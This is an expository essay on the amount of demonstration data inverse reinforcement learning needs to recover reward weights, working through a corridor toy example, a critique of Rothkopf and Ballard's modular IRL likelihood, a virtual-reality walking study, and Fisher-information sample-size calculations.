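# How much demonstration data inverse reinforcement learning needs to recover accurate reward weights

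## What does inverse reinforcement learning estimate, and when is a weight accurate?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. The agent may be a person, an animal or a program. An observer records the situations the agent was in and the actions it took, then looks for rewards that would make those actions sensible. Researchers use IRL to model human and animal behaviour, to predict where drivers and pedestrians will go next, and to teach machines tasks whose goals are hard to write down. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes a well-known case in which engineers recovered an expert helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features of flight and used them to train a helicopter to fly advanced manoeuvres.

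The amount of data the observer needs depends partly on what counts as a good estimate and partly on where the agent was when observed. Rothkopf and Ballard (2013), in *Modular inverse reinforcement learning for visuomotor behavior*, studied a simulated walker on a sidewalk and attributed the variation to "the different sensitivities to distal rewards in different parts of the data space". A distal reward is many steps ahead of the choice.

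### The decision problem

IRL borrows its model of the agent from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to act from the rewards it receives. The model is usually a Markov decision process, which consists of states (the situations the agent can be in), actions, transition probabilities (the probability of each next state, given the current state and action), a reward, and a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step it lies in the future. Vroman (2014), in *Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gives driving as an example. The state includes the car's speed, its lane and the positions of nearby cars, and on a slippery road, steering left will probably, but not certainly, put the car in the left lane. A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state.

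The Q-value connects rewards to choices. Q(s,a) is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterward.

Most of what follows uses one small example. A walker in a corridor takes one step at a time, either towards a target or away from it. Reaching the target gives a reward of 1, and nothing else gives any reward. Let d be the number of steps between the walker and the target after a step. If the walker then heads straight for the target, it collects the reward d steps later, so the Q-value of the step is γ^d. With γ = 0.9 and a target five steps away, a step towards the target leaves d = 4 and has a Q-value of 0.656, while a step away leaves d = 6 and has a Q-value of 0.531. A step that lands on the target has d = 0 and a Q-value of 1. If the reward is w instead of 1, every Q-value is multiplied by w.

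### A few weights in place of a reward for every state

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward from an agent's behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and learns a policy. Ng and Russell published the first IRL algorithms in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They covered the case where the observer knows the agent's whole policy and the more realistic case where the observer has only a finite set of trajectories. A trajectory is the sequence of state-action pairs from one run of the demonstrator, and each pair is a single observation of where the demonstrator was and what it did. Ng and Russell also identified the main obstacle, which is that many different rewards fit any given behaviour. As Vroman points out, a reward that is the same in every state always fits, because it makes every policy equally good.

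One way to shrink the problem is to assume that the observer already knows the list of things the agent might care about, and lacks only their relative importance. The reward is then a weighted sum of known features:

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + w_kφ_k(s)

Each φ is a number the observer can read off the state, such as whether the car has just hit something or is in the middle lane, and each w is a reward weight. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested their method on a grid of 128 by 128 cells divided into 64 blocks, with one feature per block, so 64 weights replaced 16,384 separate rewards. In Rothkopf and Ballard's sidewalk study, the walker has three goals (follow the path, approach targets, avoid obstacles), and the observer estimates only three weights even though the combined state space has more than 1.7 million states.

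The linear form also makes the arithmetic cheap. Multiplying a reward by w multiplies its Q-values by w, so Rothkopf and Ballard solve the decision problem once for each goal with a reward of one, and afterwards only rescale and add:

Q(s,a) = w₁Q₁(s,a) + … + w_NQ_N(s,a)

Adding the Q-values is a modelling assumption. Rothkopf and Ballard acknowledge that, in general, the Q-values of a combined task can relate to those of its parts in complicated ways, but they argue that the goals in walking are independent enough for the sum to hold.

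### From choices to a likelihood

If the demonstrator always took the best action, each observation would reveal only which action was best and nothing about the margin. Most work on reward weights therefore assumes a demonstrator who sometimes errs, and who errs less when more is at stake. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed in 2007 that the odds of an action rise exponentially with its Q-value. Written out, this is the softmax rule:

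P(a|s) = exp(ηQ(s,a)) / Σ_b exp(ηQ(s,b))

The sum in the denominator runs over all actions b available in the state. The inverse temperature η measures how reliably the demonstrator picks the best action. At η = 0 it chooses uniformly at random, and as η grows, its probability of choosing the best action approaches 1. Psychologists have used the same formula to model human choice since the 1950s.

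In the corridor, with η = 10 and the target five steps away, a walker steps towards the target 78% of the time if reaching it is worth w = 1 to the walker, 65% if w = 0.5, and 50% if w = 0. The frequency of these steps therefore gives information about the weight.

To combine observations, Ramachandran and Amir assume that the demonstrator's policy does not change over time or with what happened earlier. The probability of the whole data set, its likelihood, is then the product of the probabilities of the single choices:

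L(w) = P(a₁|s₁) × P(a₂|s₂) × … × P(a_T|s_T)

Suppose the observer sees the walker make three choices: it steps towards the target when five steps off, towards it again at four, and away from it at three. The likelihood L is 0.110 if w = 1, 0.137 if w = 0.5 and 0.125 if w = 0. Of these weights, w = 0.5 fits best, but three observations barely distinguish a target the walker values from one it ignores. The maximum likelihood estimate is the weight at which L is highest. The Bayesian version multiplies L by a prior, which represents what the observer believed beforehand, and gives a distribution over weights instead of a single value.

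In the sidewalk study, Rothkopf and Ballard's demonstrator chooses actions by softmax over Q-values summed across goals, but the likelihood they maximise is a product of separate softmax terms, one for each goal. With more than one goal, the two expressions are not equal, because the sum over alternative actions does not factor into a separate sum for each goal. The weights that maximise this likelihood may therefore differ from those of a walker who follows the summed softmax. Their simulations test the method with this mismatch included, so the errors they report include any error it causes.

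### What sets the scale of a weight

η and the weights appear in the softmax rule only as a product. A walker with η = 10 and w = 0.5 therefore behaves exactly like one with η = 5 and w = 1, and nobody could tell them apart from a record of their steps. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) compares the choice of scale to counting in dollars or in cents, and adds that giving the same bonus in every state doesn't change any decision either.

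An observer has to set the scale of the weights by convention, and there are two common ways to do it. One is to fix η, which makes the weights absolute numbers in units of the demonstrator's unreliability. The other is to make the weights sum to one, so that each is a share of the total and η measures the overall strength of preference. Rothkopf and Ballard do the second, but also treat η as given. They constrain the weights because the likelihood could otherwise rise without limit as the weights grow. This does happen when every recorded action is the best one available, but a few mistakes in the record are enough to give a softmax likelihood over the summed Q-values a peak.

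With only one target, the sum-to-one rule would force w = 1 and leave nothing to estimate, so the one-target corridor always comes with a known η. Fixing the scale is enough to determine the weights only because the feature list is short and given in advance. If the reward could take any value in any state, behaviour would not determine a state-dependent term in it, as *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains.

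### Weight error, policy loss and prediction

Once the scale is fixed, accuracy can be measured by the distance between the estimated and true weights, called the weight error. Rothkopf and Ballard report it as a root mean square (RMS), which is the square root of the average squared error across the weights. Many users of IRL, however, want a robot that does the job well or a forecast of what a pedestrian will do next, and do not care about the weights themselves.

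The measure for the robot is policy loss, which is how much reward, under the true weights, an agent loses by acting on the estimated weights instead. A third measure is prediction accuracy, or how close the estimated probability of each action is to its actual probability. An estimate can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

Now the corridor has a second target, with A at one end and B at the other, eight steps apart with seven positions between them. The walk ends at whichever target the walker reaches first. The weights sum to one and γ is 0.9. When the Q-values are added up, the better step is towards A whenever w_A γ^a exceeds w_B γ^b, where a and b are the walker's distances to A and B. An exact calculation for this corridor picks the same step. The condition is hardest to meet right beside B, where a = 7 and b = 1, but even there the better step is towards A if w_A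 is more than 1.88 times w_B.

Suppose instead that the true weights are 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, and the estimates are 0.7 and 0.3. The estimate gives B three times its true weight, and the RMS error is 0.2 on a scale from zero to one. Yet the better step is towards A from all seven positions under both sets of weights, so an agent that acts on the estimate has zero policy loss. Any estimate of w_A above about 0.65 would produce the same behaviour. If the demonstrator never erred, no number of demonstrations in this corridor would show which of those values was right.

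A softmax demonstrator does behave differently under the true and estimated weights, though sometimes only slightly. With η = 10, a walker halfway between the targets steps towards A 75% of the time under the true weights, but the estimate predicts 64%. Right beside B, the figures are 67% and 53%. The estimate therefore predicts the walker's steps poorly, even though it has no policy loss. With η = 1, the walker is less reliable and the halfway figures become 53% and 51%, so the prediction is nearly perfect even though the weights are as wrong as before.

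A small weight error can also change the agent's behavior. If the true weights are 0.51 and 0.49 and the estimate swaps them, the weight error is only 0.02, but the agent now walks to the wrong target from the halfway point. This loses it only about 0.015 of a unit. Arora and Doshi warn of a more serious case, in which two policies differ in just one state, but that state determines whether the task succeeds. Counting matching actions would not reveal this. They conclude that an evaluator should compare the values of the two policies under the true reward, which is the same as measuring policy loss. That is sound advice for building robots, but less so for a psychologist who wants to know how much a person minds bumping into things, because the psychologist is trying to measure the weight itself.

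Abbeel and Ng prove that their algorithm performs nearly as well as the expert, as measured by the expert's own reward, but say in the same paper that it may never recover that reward. The proof works because a policy's value is the sum of each reward weight times the discounted amount of the corresponding feature that the policy collects. If a learner closely matches the expert's feature amounts, its value will be close to the expert's whatever the weights are, so it doesn't need to find them.

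The targets can still share an estimator. Ramachandran and Amir showed that the average reward over the Bayesian distribution has the smallest expected squared error, and that the best policy for that average has the smallest expected policy loss. The targets differ in when the estimate becomes good enough. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) also treats parameter error, the mismatch between predicted and actual trajectories, and the performance gap as different quantities. Unlike a plain RMS, its parameter error gives more weight to combinations of parameters that strongly affect behaviour, so a bound on it may permit a large error in a weight that barely affects what the demonstrator does.

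### Pairs, trajectories and simulator queries

Claims about how much data IRL needs also use different units. Rothkopf and Ballard count state-action pairs, and one 40-metre walk in their simulation supplies 300 of them. Abbeel and Ng count trajectories, as do Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour. One trajectory and 300 state-action pairs may therefore be the same amount of data.

Converting between runs and state-action pairs takes more than multiplying by the length of a run. The softmax choices are independent of one another given the states, so each pair contributes its own factor to the likelihood. But the states are not independent, because each depends on the one before it. A walk that starts eight steps from a target and goes straight there yields eight pairs, one from each distance. Eight walks that start next to the target and reach it at once also yield eight pairs, but all from the same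 spot.

Some theoretical papers count a third quantity, the number of queries to a simulator. In each query, the learner names a state and an action, and the simulator returns a next state drawn from the transition probabilities. These queries help a learner that doesn't know the transition probabilities and needs them to compute Q-values. They contain no choices by the demonstrator, so they add no information about the weights when the transitions are already known, as in the corridor.

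## How many observations did the studies of walking need?

Two studies estimated the reward weights behind walking, the first from a simulated walker and the second from people in virtual reality. Both used about 300 state-action pairs at a time. The researchers set the simulated walker's weights themselves, so they could check their estimates against the true values. People's true weights are unknown, so the second study tested how well its estimates predicted where a person would step.

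### A walker with three small problems

Rothkopf and Ballard call their method modular inverse reinforcement learning. Each module is a small decision problem for one goal, with its own states and reward. The modules share one set of actions because the walker has only one body. To support this picture of the mind, Rothkopf and Ballard cite an experiment by Gershman, Pesaran and Daw (2009) in which people chose with both hands at once and received a separate reward for each hand. A model with separate values for the two hands described their choices better than one without separate values.

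The simulated walker moves down a sidewalk scattered with targets and obstacles. In the target and obstacle modules, its state is the distance and heading angle to a target or an obstacle. The walkway module uses the distance from the centre line instead. Angles are divided into equal steps from 50 degrees on one side to 50 degrees on the other, but the distance bins widen as objects get farther away. By the formula in the paper, half the bins cover the first two metres and another quarter cover the next two. The walker collects a target by coming within 20 centimetres of its centre.

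Each of the three modules has 121 states, for a total of 363. The joint problem has 121 × 121 × 121 states, one for every combination of module states. With five actions per state, the modules need 1,815 Q-values, while the joint problem would need more than 8 million. Rothkopf and Ballard knew of no IRL method that could infer a reward over the full joint space.

The three weights sum to one, so the observer has to estimate only two of them, which is unlikely to take thousands of observations. The method needs only a modest amount of data largely because the observer already knows where the rewards are, how the walker moves, and which three goals the walker might have.

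### Two estimators

The first estimator is maximum likelihood. To find the peak of the log-likelihood, Rothkopf and Ballard compute its slope with respect to each weight. Apart from a term that keeps the sum of the weights at one, the slope for goal m is

η Σ_t [Q_m(s_t,a_t) − Q̄_m(s_t)]

where Q_m is the Q-value for a reward of one and Q̄_m is its average over the available actions, weighted by the probabilities that the current estimate gives them. If the walker's recorded steps served goal m better than the current weight predicts, the bracket is positive on average and the weight should rise. At the peak the slopes are zero, so the program searches for weights that make the squared slopes as small as possible.

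The second estimator adds an L1 penalty, a term proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Statisticians use such penalties to push small weights to exactly zero, which would be useful when the list of possible goals is long and the walker ignores most of them.

However, if the weights sum to one and none is negative, their absolute values also sum to one, so the penalty is the same for every candidate and doesn't affect which one is chosen. The printed constraint requires only that the weights sum to one, so the penalty can matter if the search considers negative weights.

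Rothkopf and Ballard also describe a Bayesian version that samples sets of weights in proportion to their posterior probability. It takes less computation than Ramachandran and Amir's original sampler because it only rescales Q-values it already has, while the original had to update the policy for every reward it tried.

### Errors across the range of weights

For the main test, Rothkopf and Ballard varied the true weights in steps of 0.1 and ran 100 simulations for each of the 66 combinations that sum to one, including those with zeros. Plain maximum likelihood gave an RMS error of around 0.1 for most combinations and never more than 0.3. With the penalty, the error was below 0.15 for almost all of them. When the walker ignored either targets or obstacles, making one true weight zero, the error stayed below 0.08.

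An observer who looked at no data and guessed one third for every weight would have an RMS error of 0.27 over the 66 combinations. An error of 0.1 is a real improvement on that, but an error of 0.3 is worse than the guess for 48 of the 66. The guess is more accurate when the weights are fairly even. In the paper's standard example, the weights are 0.5 for targets, 0.3 for obstacles and 0.2 for the walkway, and the guess has an RMS error of only 0.125.

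The improvement from the penalty is probably a best case. Rothkopf and Ballard tried several penalty strengths and kept the one with the smallest total deviation from the true weights, over the same settings they then reported. Someone with real data could not choose the strength this way, because they would not know the true weights. I expect the resulting bias to be moderate, since one tuned number cannot fit thousands of simulations very closely, but the results without the penalty are the safer guide to what a new user would get.

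The walks varied a great deal, even between walkers with identical weights. A walker rewarded only for avoiding obstacles gets no reward for staying on the path or going anywhere in particular, and in the simulations it wandered off to the corners of the area. Rothkopf and Ballard measured how far 100 walks with exactly the demonstrator's weights strayed from the demonstrator's own walk, then did the same for walks with the estimated weights. In both cases the deviations were largest where obstacle avoidance dominated, yet the weight estimates from the same data were not especially variable. A large gap between two walks is therefore weak evidence that the walkers' weights differ.

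### One walk of 300 steps

To test how the error depends on the amount of data, Rothkopf and Ballard ran the walker 100 times with different object layouts, starting points and reward weights, then estimated the weights from varying amounts of the recorded data. According to the text, a single walk of 300 pairs, about one every 13 centimetres, brings the average error within an RMS of 0.02.

However, the caption of the corresponding plot gives the error as a mean squared error. A mean squared error of 0.02 is an RMS error of √0.02, or about 0.14, which is seven times as large. If 0.02 is the RMS error, one walk determines the weights almost exactly, but if it is the mean squared error, the estimate from one walk is about as accurate as guessing one third for each weight when the true weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

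The larger figure fits the rest of the paper better. In the main test, errors were around 0.1 for most weights, and with the penalty almost all were below 0.15. The walker in that test also took 300 steps on each layout. If each estimate came from one layout, as the description suggests, an average error of 0.02 from the same amount of data is hard to explain. The text most likely mislabels a number from the plot.

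Either figure also depends on the walker's inverse temperature η and discount factor, which Rothkopf and Ballard do not report. If η were near zero, 300 steps would provide very little information about the reward weights. The figure of 300 pairs is therefore a result for one walker on one kind of sidewalk.

### Crowded sidewalks and misread positions

The remark about distal rewards introduces this data-size test and gives a reason why the number of observations needed can vary. The test doesn't examine that reason, because it changes the layout, the starting point and the weights together and then averages over all of them. A test of distance would keep the weights, η and the number of pairs fixed, and vary only how far the walker was from the reward when it chose.

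In another simulation, Rothkopf and Ballard varied the number of targets or obstacles from 10 to 100, with 100 runs for each number. The estimates stayed accurate down to about 20 objects but were clearly wrong with fewer. The researchers attributed the errors to the walker visiting only a small part of the module's states. Twenty objects on a 40-metre walkway is one every two metres, so the method needs a fairly crowded walkway. With fewer objects, the nearest one is also farther away on average, so the errors could arise because distant rewards are hard to measure or simply because the states lack variety.

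The last simulation tested what happens when the observer misjudges where the walker is. Rothkopf and Ballard randomly replaced recorded states with neighbouring ones, more often for the large states far from an object than for the small ones close to it. At the highest noise level, they replaced the farthest states every time and the nearest 9% of the time. The weight estimates changed little.

This test is gentler than it sounds, because most of the noise falls where neighbouring states have similar Q-values and confusing them has little effect. An eye tracker or camera that misplaced nearby objects by one bin would probably harm the estimates more. The result gives some indirect support to the remark about distal rewards, because scrambling the distant states would very likely harm the estimates if they relied heavily on those states.

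### A separate softmax for every goal

The most serious problem is the mismatch between the walker's choices and the likelihood. The walker follows a joint rule, one softmax over its summed Q-values. Rothkopf and Ballard start their derivation from the same rule, but in the next line they replace it with a split rule, which has one softmax term per goal:

Π_n [exp(η w_nQ_n(s,a)) / Σ_b exp(η w_nQ_n(s,b))]

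They present the step as a rearrangement, but only the numerators are equal.

Suppose, for example, that there are two actions and two goals. After multiplication by η and the weights, the first goal gives the actions values of 1 and 0, and the second gives them values of 0 and 1. Each action has a total of 1, so the joint rule gives each a probability of 0.5. Under the split rule, the first action gets 0.73 from the first goal and 0.27 from the second, and the product is about 0.20. The second action also gets 0.20. The two probabilities add up to 0.39, but they should add up to 1 because the walker must take one of the two actions.

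The split rule describes a different situation, in which two independent walkers, one for each goal, both happen to take the recorded action. The missing 0.61 is the probability that they go different ways. Dividing the split probability by the probability that they agree gives back the joint rule exactly, so for each observation

log(split) = log(joint) + log(probability of agreement)

The last term depends on the weights, so it can move the peak of the likelihood. This unwanted term enters once for every observation, so it grows with the data set, and the error it causes doesn't average out.

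The corridor with two targets shows roughly how large the error can be. Suppose the true weights are 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, with η = 10 and γ = 0.9, and the observer has an unlimited record of steps from the halfway point. The walker steps towards A 57% of the time. The joint rule recovers the weight of 0.6, whereas the split rule peaks at 0.72 for A and 0.28 for B. The split rule exaggerates the preference for A because its separate term for B leaves out A. When the walker moves away from B because A attracts it more, only a low weight on B can account for the step in that term.

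With true weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the split rule exaggerates the difference so much that it peaks outside the range from 0 to 1, at 1.39 for A and −0.39 for B. If the observer rules out negative weights, it peaks at 1 and 0. This could be one way the L1 penalty helped Rothkopf and Ballard, since its only effect when the weights sum to one is to discourage negative weights. But the penalty's strength was only 0.0001, against a log-likelihood summed over hundreds of choices, and it is unclear from the formulas why such a small term improved the estimates as much as it did.

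The distortion can also be towards equal weights. If both targets are equally far away on the same side, every step moves towards both or neither, so under the joint rule the steps give no information about how the total weight is divided between them. The split rule still has a peak at equal weights. In states where only one goal affects the choice, the two rules lead to the same estimate. A long walk past many objects contains all of these situations, and the distortions towards uneven and even weights may partly cancel.

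The separate denominators also appear in the printed slope and in the function that the program minimises, so they are probably more than a slip in one equation. The program could still differ from the paper. If it did use the split rule, an error of 0.14 is easily large enough to include the distortion, but an RMS of 0.02 would be possible only if there were almost no distortion on these sidewalks.

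### Twenty-five people in virtual reality

In *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior* (2018), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, including Rothkopf and Ballard, applied a revised version of the method to people. Twenty-five undergraduates at the University of Texas at Austin walked through a virtual room of 8.5 by 7.3 metres wearing head-mounted displays. The room contained a curved path on the floor, 12 blue spheres as targets and 12 red cubes as obstacles. An object disappeared when someone walked into it.

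Everyone did four tasks: follow the path, follow it while avoiding obstacles, follow it while collecting targets, and do all three. The researchers set people's priorities with instructions and sounds, not with pay for good performance. They played a fanfare for a target and a buzzer for an obstacle when these mattered to the task, and a soft pop when they didn't. Each person walked four trials of each task, each with a new path and arrangement of objects.

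The revised likelihood uses the joint rule, with one denominator that covers all goals and all objects. Zhang and colleagues say only that they "derive a slightly different objective function" and do not discuss the error in the earlier one. In slides on the project, *Modeling Sensorimotor Behavior through Modular Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Discount Factors*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) explain that the new method also estimates discount factors and can handle several nearby objects, whereas the older one considered only the nearest of each kind.

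The Q-value of a step has the same form as in the corridor. For fixed discount factors, the likelihood has no false peaks in the rewards, so the program can try a grid of discount factors and fit the rewards at each point. It can still use the L1 penalty, but the best penalty strength was close to zero. Zhang and colleagues think this is because there were only three modules. But Rothkopf and Ballard's walker also had three, and the penalty made a clear difference there, which again suggests something unusual in the older estimator.

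Zhang and colleagues tested the method in a simulated grid world that resembled the room before they applied it to people. They report that, with enough data, it accurately recovered the true rewards and discount factors. It also needed significantly fewer samples than standard Bayesian IRL to predict actions well, and the penalty reduced the number further when some modules were irrelevant to the task. Because they compared sample sizes for predicting actions, the comparison doesn't show how many samples the method needs to recover accurate weights.

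With the human data, the researchers estimated each person's rewards and discount factors from three trials of a task and tested them on the fourth, then repeated this with each trial as the test. One trial gave about 100 pairs, so each estimate used about 300, the same as one walk of the simulated walker. The human pairs may contain less information, however, because the likelihood treats every pair as an independent choice. The simulated walker does draw a new action at every step, but a person probably crosses the room in a few dozen strides, so 100 pairs would mean several per stride, and people are unlikely to make a new decision for each one.

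### What the predictions reveal about the weights

To test the predictions, Zhang and colleagues placed the model in the same position as the person and measured the angle between its preferred direction and the direction the person took. The model chose among 16 directions, 22.5 degrees apart. A direction picked at random would be off by 90 degrees on average. These are the mean errors in degrees:

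| Model | Path only | Path and obstacles | Path and targets | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian IRL without modules | 53.9 | 53.4 | 59.9 | 51.1 |
| Modular, discount factor fixed at 0.1 | 31.7 | 39.4 | 36.2 | 41.4 |
| Modular, discount factor fixed at 0.99 | 18.2 | 27.6 | 28.6 | 31.6 |
| Modular, rewards set by the instructions | 17.7 | 27.7 | 30.0 | 29.8 |
| Full modular model | 17.9 | 27.4 | 27.0 | 27.7 |

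The full model's error is roughly half or less that of Bayesian IRL. Most of the gap remains when the modular model has a fixed discount factor of 0.99, so estimating the discount factors cannot be the main reason for it. Modules make the problem much smaller, whereas the Bayesian method had to approximate a large joint state space with little data. The comparison supports modular IRL as a practical method for this room, but part of the difference may come from how well each model represents the room.

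The model in the fourth row matters more for the question of weights. The researchers estimated only its discount factors and set the reward for each goal by hand: 1 for the path and for targets the person was told to collect, −1 for obstacles the person was told to avoid, and 0 for anything irrelevant. This model predicted people's directions as well as the full model in the first two tasks and was only two to three degrees worse in the others. Because a model with hand-set rewards can predict direction this well, the full model's accuracy is weak evidence that its weights are right.

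Zhang and colleagues also used a second measure, which separated the models better. They let each model walk the whole room and counted the targets it collected and the obstacles it hit. The full model came closest to the human counts. The model with its discount factor fixed at 0.99 hit similar numbers of objects whatever the instructions, although its single steps had been nearly as accurate as the full model's in the task with obstacles. Small errors in direction can add up over a walk, so whole-walk counts are a stricter test than single steps, but they still test the weights only indirectly, through behaviour.

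### Checking weights without knowing the truth

The estimates changed with the instructions as expected. Obstacles received more weight when people had to avoid them, and targets received more when people had to collect them. Obstacles kept some weight even when the instructions made them irrelevant, and people did leave the path to walk around them. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is a habit carried over from real obstacles.

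The researchers also checked whether the weights carried over from one task to another. For each person, they took the obstacle weight from the task with obstacles, the target weight from the task with targets, and the average of the path weights from both, and rescaled the three to sum to one. They compared these with the weights estimated from the task with all three goals. Averaged across people, the combined weights were 0.177 for targets, 0.415 for obstacles and 0.408 for the path, and the direct estimates were 0.180, 0.422 and 0.398.

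The agreement is close, but it is between averages over 25 people, in which individual errors largely cancel. An error that affected all the tasks alike would also leave the agreement intact. For example, if people do not simply add up the values of their goals, the model could give the same wrong weights in every task. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they defined the states and modules by hand, without knowing how people divide up the task, and that other ways of combining the modules might explain behaviour better.

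The published figures give a rough upper limit on the random part of the error for one person. In the task with all three goals, the standard errors of the average weights were 0.017, 0.029 and 0.031. With 25 people, these correspond to standard deviations between people of about 0.09, 0.15 and 0.16. That spread includes both real differences between people and random errors in the estimates. If the two are independent, the random error in one person's weights has an RMS of at most about 0.13. It is probably smaller, because a statistical test in the study found differences between people under the same instructions, but these averages are not enough to work out how much smaller. The limit also does not cover errors that everyone's estimates share.

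## How fast does the error shrink as observations accumulate?

For a softmax demonstrator, the typical weight error falls as one over the square root of the number of pairs, so halving the error takes four times the data. This rate is much more general than Rothkopf and Ballard's figure of 300 pairs, which is specific to their simulation. Their result can be read as an RMS error of either 0.14 or 0.02. If one walk of 300 pairs gives an error of 0.14, and all of that error is random, an observer would need about 50 walks, or 15,000 pairs, to reach 0.02.

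### What one choice contributes

The law follows from the softmax rule. Take the simple case first, in which each Q-value is a weighted sum of the Q-values for a reward of one. If the demonstrator takes action a in state s, the choice adds this term to the slope of the log-likelihood for goal m:

η[Q_m(s,a) − Q̄_m(s)]

The term has the same form as in Rothkopf and Ballard's estimator, except that the average Q̄_m uses the joint softmax probabilities. It raises or lowers the estimated weight, but at the true weights these changes average to zero, because the demonstrator chooses each action with the probability the model assigns to it. Vroman proves the corresponding result for her maximum likelihood method, whose expected gradient is zero at the expert's reward.

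The pulls cancel only on average, and their spread measures how strongly the data can discriminate between weights. Fisher information is the mean square of the pull. For a single weight it is η² times the variance of the unit-reward Q-values over the actions the demonstrator might take. For several weights it is a matrix with one entry for each pair of goals j and m:

I_jm(s) = η² Cov[Q_j(s,a), Q_m(s,a)]

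A choice is therefore informative when the actions differ in how well they serve the goal and at least two of them have a real chance of being chosen.

Fisher information is also the curvature of the log-likelihood. If the curve bends sharply at its peak, few nearby weights fit the data almost as well. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, use the same formula for a game in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds by softmax. They note that the curvature from one observation is the same whichever action the follower takes. For any assumed weights, an observer can therefore calculate how much information a choice will provide about the weights before seeing it.

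Because the likelihood is a product over choices, its logarithm is a sum, and so is the information. With enough data, the covariance of the estimated weights is roughly the inverse of that sum:

Cov(ŵ) ≈ [I(s₁) + I(s₂) + … + I(s_n)]⁻¹

With one weight and n choices that each carry information I, the standard error (the typical size of the random error) is 1/√(nI).

### A walker one step from the target

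Suppose the walker in the one-target corridor is one step from the target, with γ = 0.9, η = 10 and a true weight of 1. A step onto the target has a Q-value of 1, and a step away leaves the walker two steps off, with a Q-value of 0.81. The difference is 0.19, and the walker steps onto the target 87% of the time. With two actions, the variance is the product of their probabilities times the squared difference, so

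I = 10² × 0.870 × 0.130 × 0.19² ≈ 0.409

A standard error of 0.1 takes about 245 such choices. A standard error of 0.05 takes about 980, and 0.01 takes about 24,500.

These numbers are large because the weight has only a modest effect on behaviour. A walker with a weight of 0.9 steps onto the target 85% of the time, and one with a weight of 1.1 does so 89%. The observer has to tell these walkers apart by counting steps, and a percentage counted over 245 steps has a standard error of about two points.

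The formula also assumes that every pair is a separate decision. If a person in the virtual-reality study made a new decision only once every four pairs, 300 pairs contain only as much information as 75 separate decisions, so the true standard error is twice what the formula gives.

### Several weights at once

With several weights, the data may determine some combinations well and others badly. Suppose two goals are equally informative, and let ρ be the correlation between their unit-reward Q-values across the actions the demonstrator might take, pooled over the whole record. The variance of each estimated weight is then

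1 / [nI(1 − ρ²)]

When most targets on a sidewalk lie on the path, a step towards a target usually also follows the path, so ρ is high. If estimating either weight alone with a standard error of 0.1 takes 245 choices, estimating both to the same precision takes about 1,290 when ρ = 0.9 and about 12,300 when ρ = 0.99.

The sum of these two weights is easy to estimate because both goals push the walker in the same direction, and the sum determines how strongly. With ρ = 0.9, estimating the difference equally well takes 19 times as much data. An RMS over the weights averages the squared errors, so most of it comes from the combination of weights that is estimated least accurately.

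Making the weights sum to one removes one unknown, which can help a lot or not at all. In the corridor with targets A and B at opposite ends, true weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and η = 10, about 53 choices from the halfway point give a standard error of 0.1. Every step moves toward one target and away from the other, so it provides information about how the total divides between them. If both targets were equally far away on the same side, no number of choices would be enough to estimate that division.

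Bergerault and colleagues point out that responses to one fixed strategy cannot determine more weights than the number of actions minus one. The corridor has only two actions, so each state gives information about just one combination of weights. To estimate two free weights, the observer must see the walker choose in at least two states that give information about different combinations.

In an experiment by Vroman, learners with more weights needed more data. She generated random 3 × 3 grids in which the true reward was linear in three features, and gave each learner one expert trajectory per grid. A learner that used the three features directly performed optimally after five examples. Learners that used products of two or three features, and so had more weights to fit, needed at least 25. She measured the reward the learners collected on new grids, so the experiment is only indirect evidence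 about weight error.

### When the weights change the plan

In the one-target corridor, doubling the weight doubles the Q-values because the walker's best route stays the same. In most problems, changing the weight also changes what the demonstrator will do later. For example, a walker that puts more weight on avoiding obstacles will take detours later in its route, so its Q-values are no longer linear in the weight.

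Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the formula still holds with one substitution. Their demonstrator maximises its reward plus a bonus for the randomness of its choices, which makes it choose by softmax at every step. When a weight changes slightly, each Q-value changes in proportion to the total amount of the corresponding feature that the demonstrator expects to collect after the action, if it keeps to its current policy. The information from a choice is therefore

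I(s) = η² × covariance, over the actions, of the expected feature totals

The formula has no term for the change of policy because the current policy is already the best one for the current weights, so a small departure from it has no first-order effect on the value. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour consider a fixed number of steps without discounting, but the same argument with a discount factor gives discounted totals. In the corridor, the feature is being at the target and its discounted total is γ^d, so the formula reduces to the earlier one.

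The substitution depends on how the demonstrator values its future. In Vroman's model, the value of a state is the softmax-weighted average of its Q-values, with no bonus for randomness. The demonstrator's policy does not maximise that average, so changing the policy changes the value. Her program therefore has to calculate how both the Q-values and the action probabilities change with each weight in every round. The square-root law still applies, but the information in each pair is different.

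### Too few choices, or too few mistakes

The standard error formula is a large-sample approximation. For ten choices made one step from the target, it gives a standard error of 0.49, but there is a 25% chance that all ten choices step onto the target. The likelihood then keeps rising as the weight grows, so the maximum likelihood estimate is infinite. The chance of this falls to 6% with 20 choices and 0.1% with 50. Even when the estimate is finite, it tends to be too high, by about 0.03 with 50 choices and less than 0.01 with 245.

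A very reliable demonstrator causes the same trouble in much larger samples. At η = 50, the walker steps the wrong way from this position about once in 13,400 choices. According to the formula, 14,800 choices give a standard error of 0.1, but about a third of records that long contain no mistakes and lead to an infinite estimate. At η = 1, the walker steps onto the target only 55% of the time. Its choices barely depend on the weight, so the observer needs about 11,200 of them. An observer learns most from a demonstrator who usually gets it right but makes mistakes often enough for the observer to count them.

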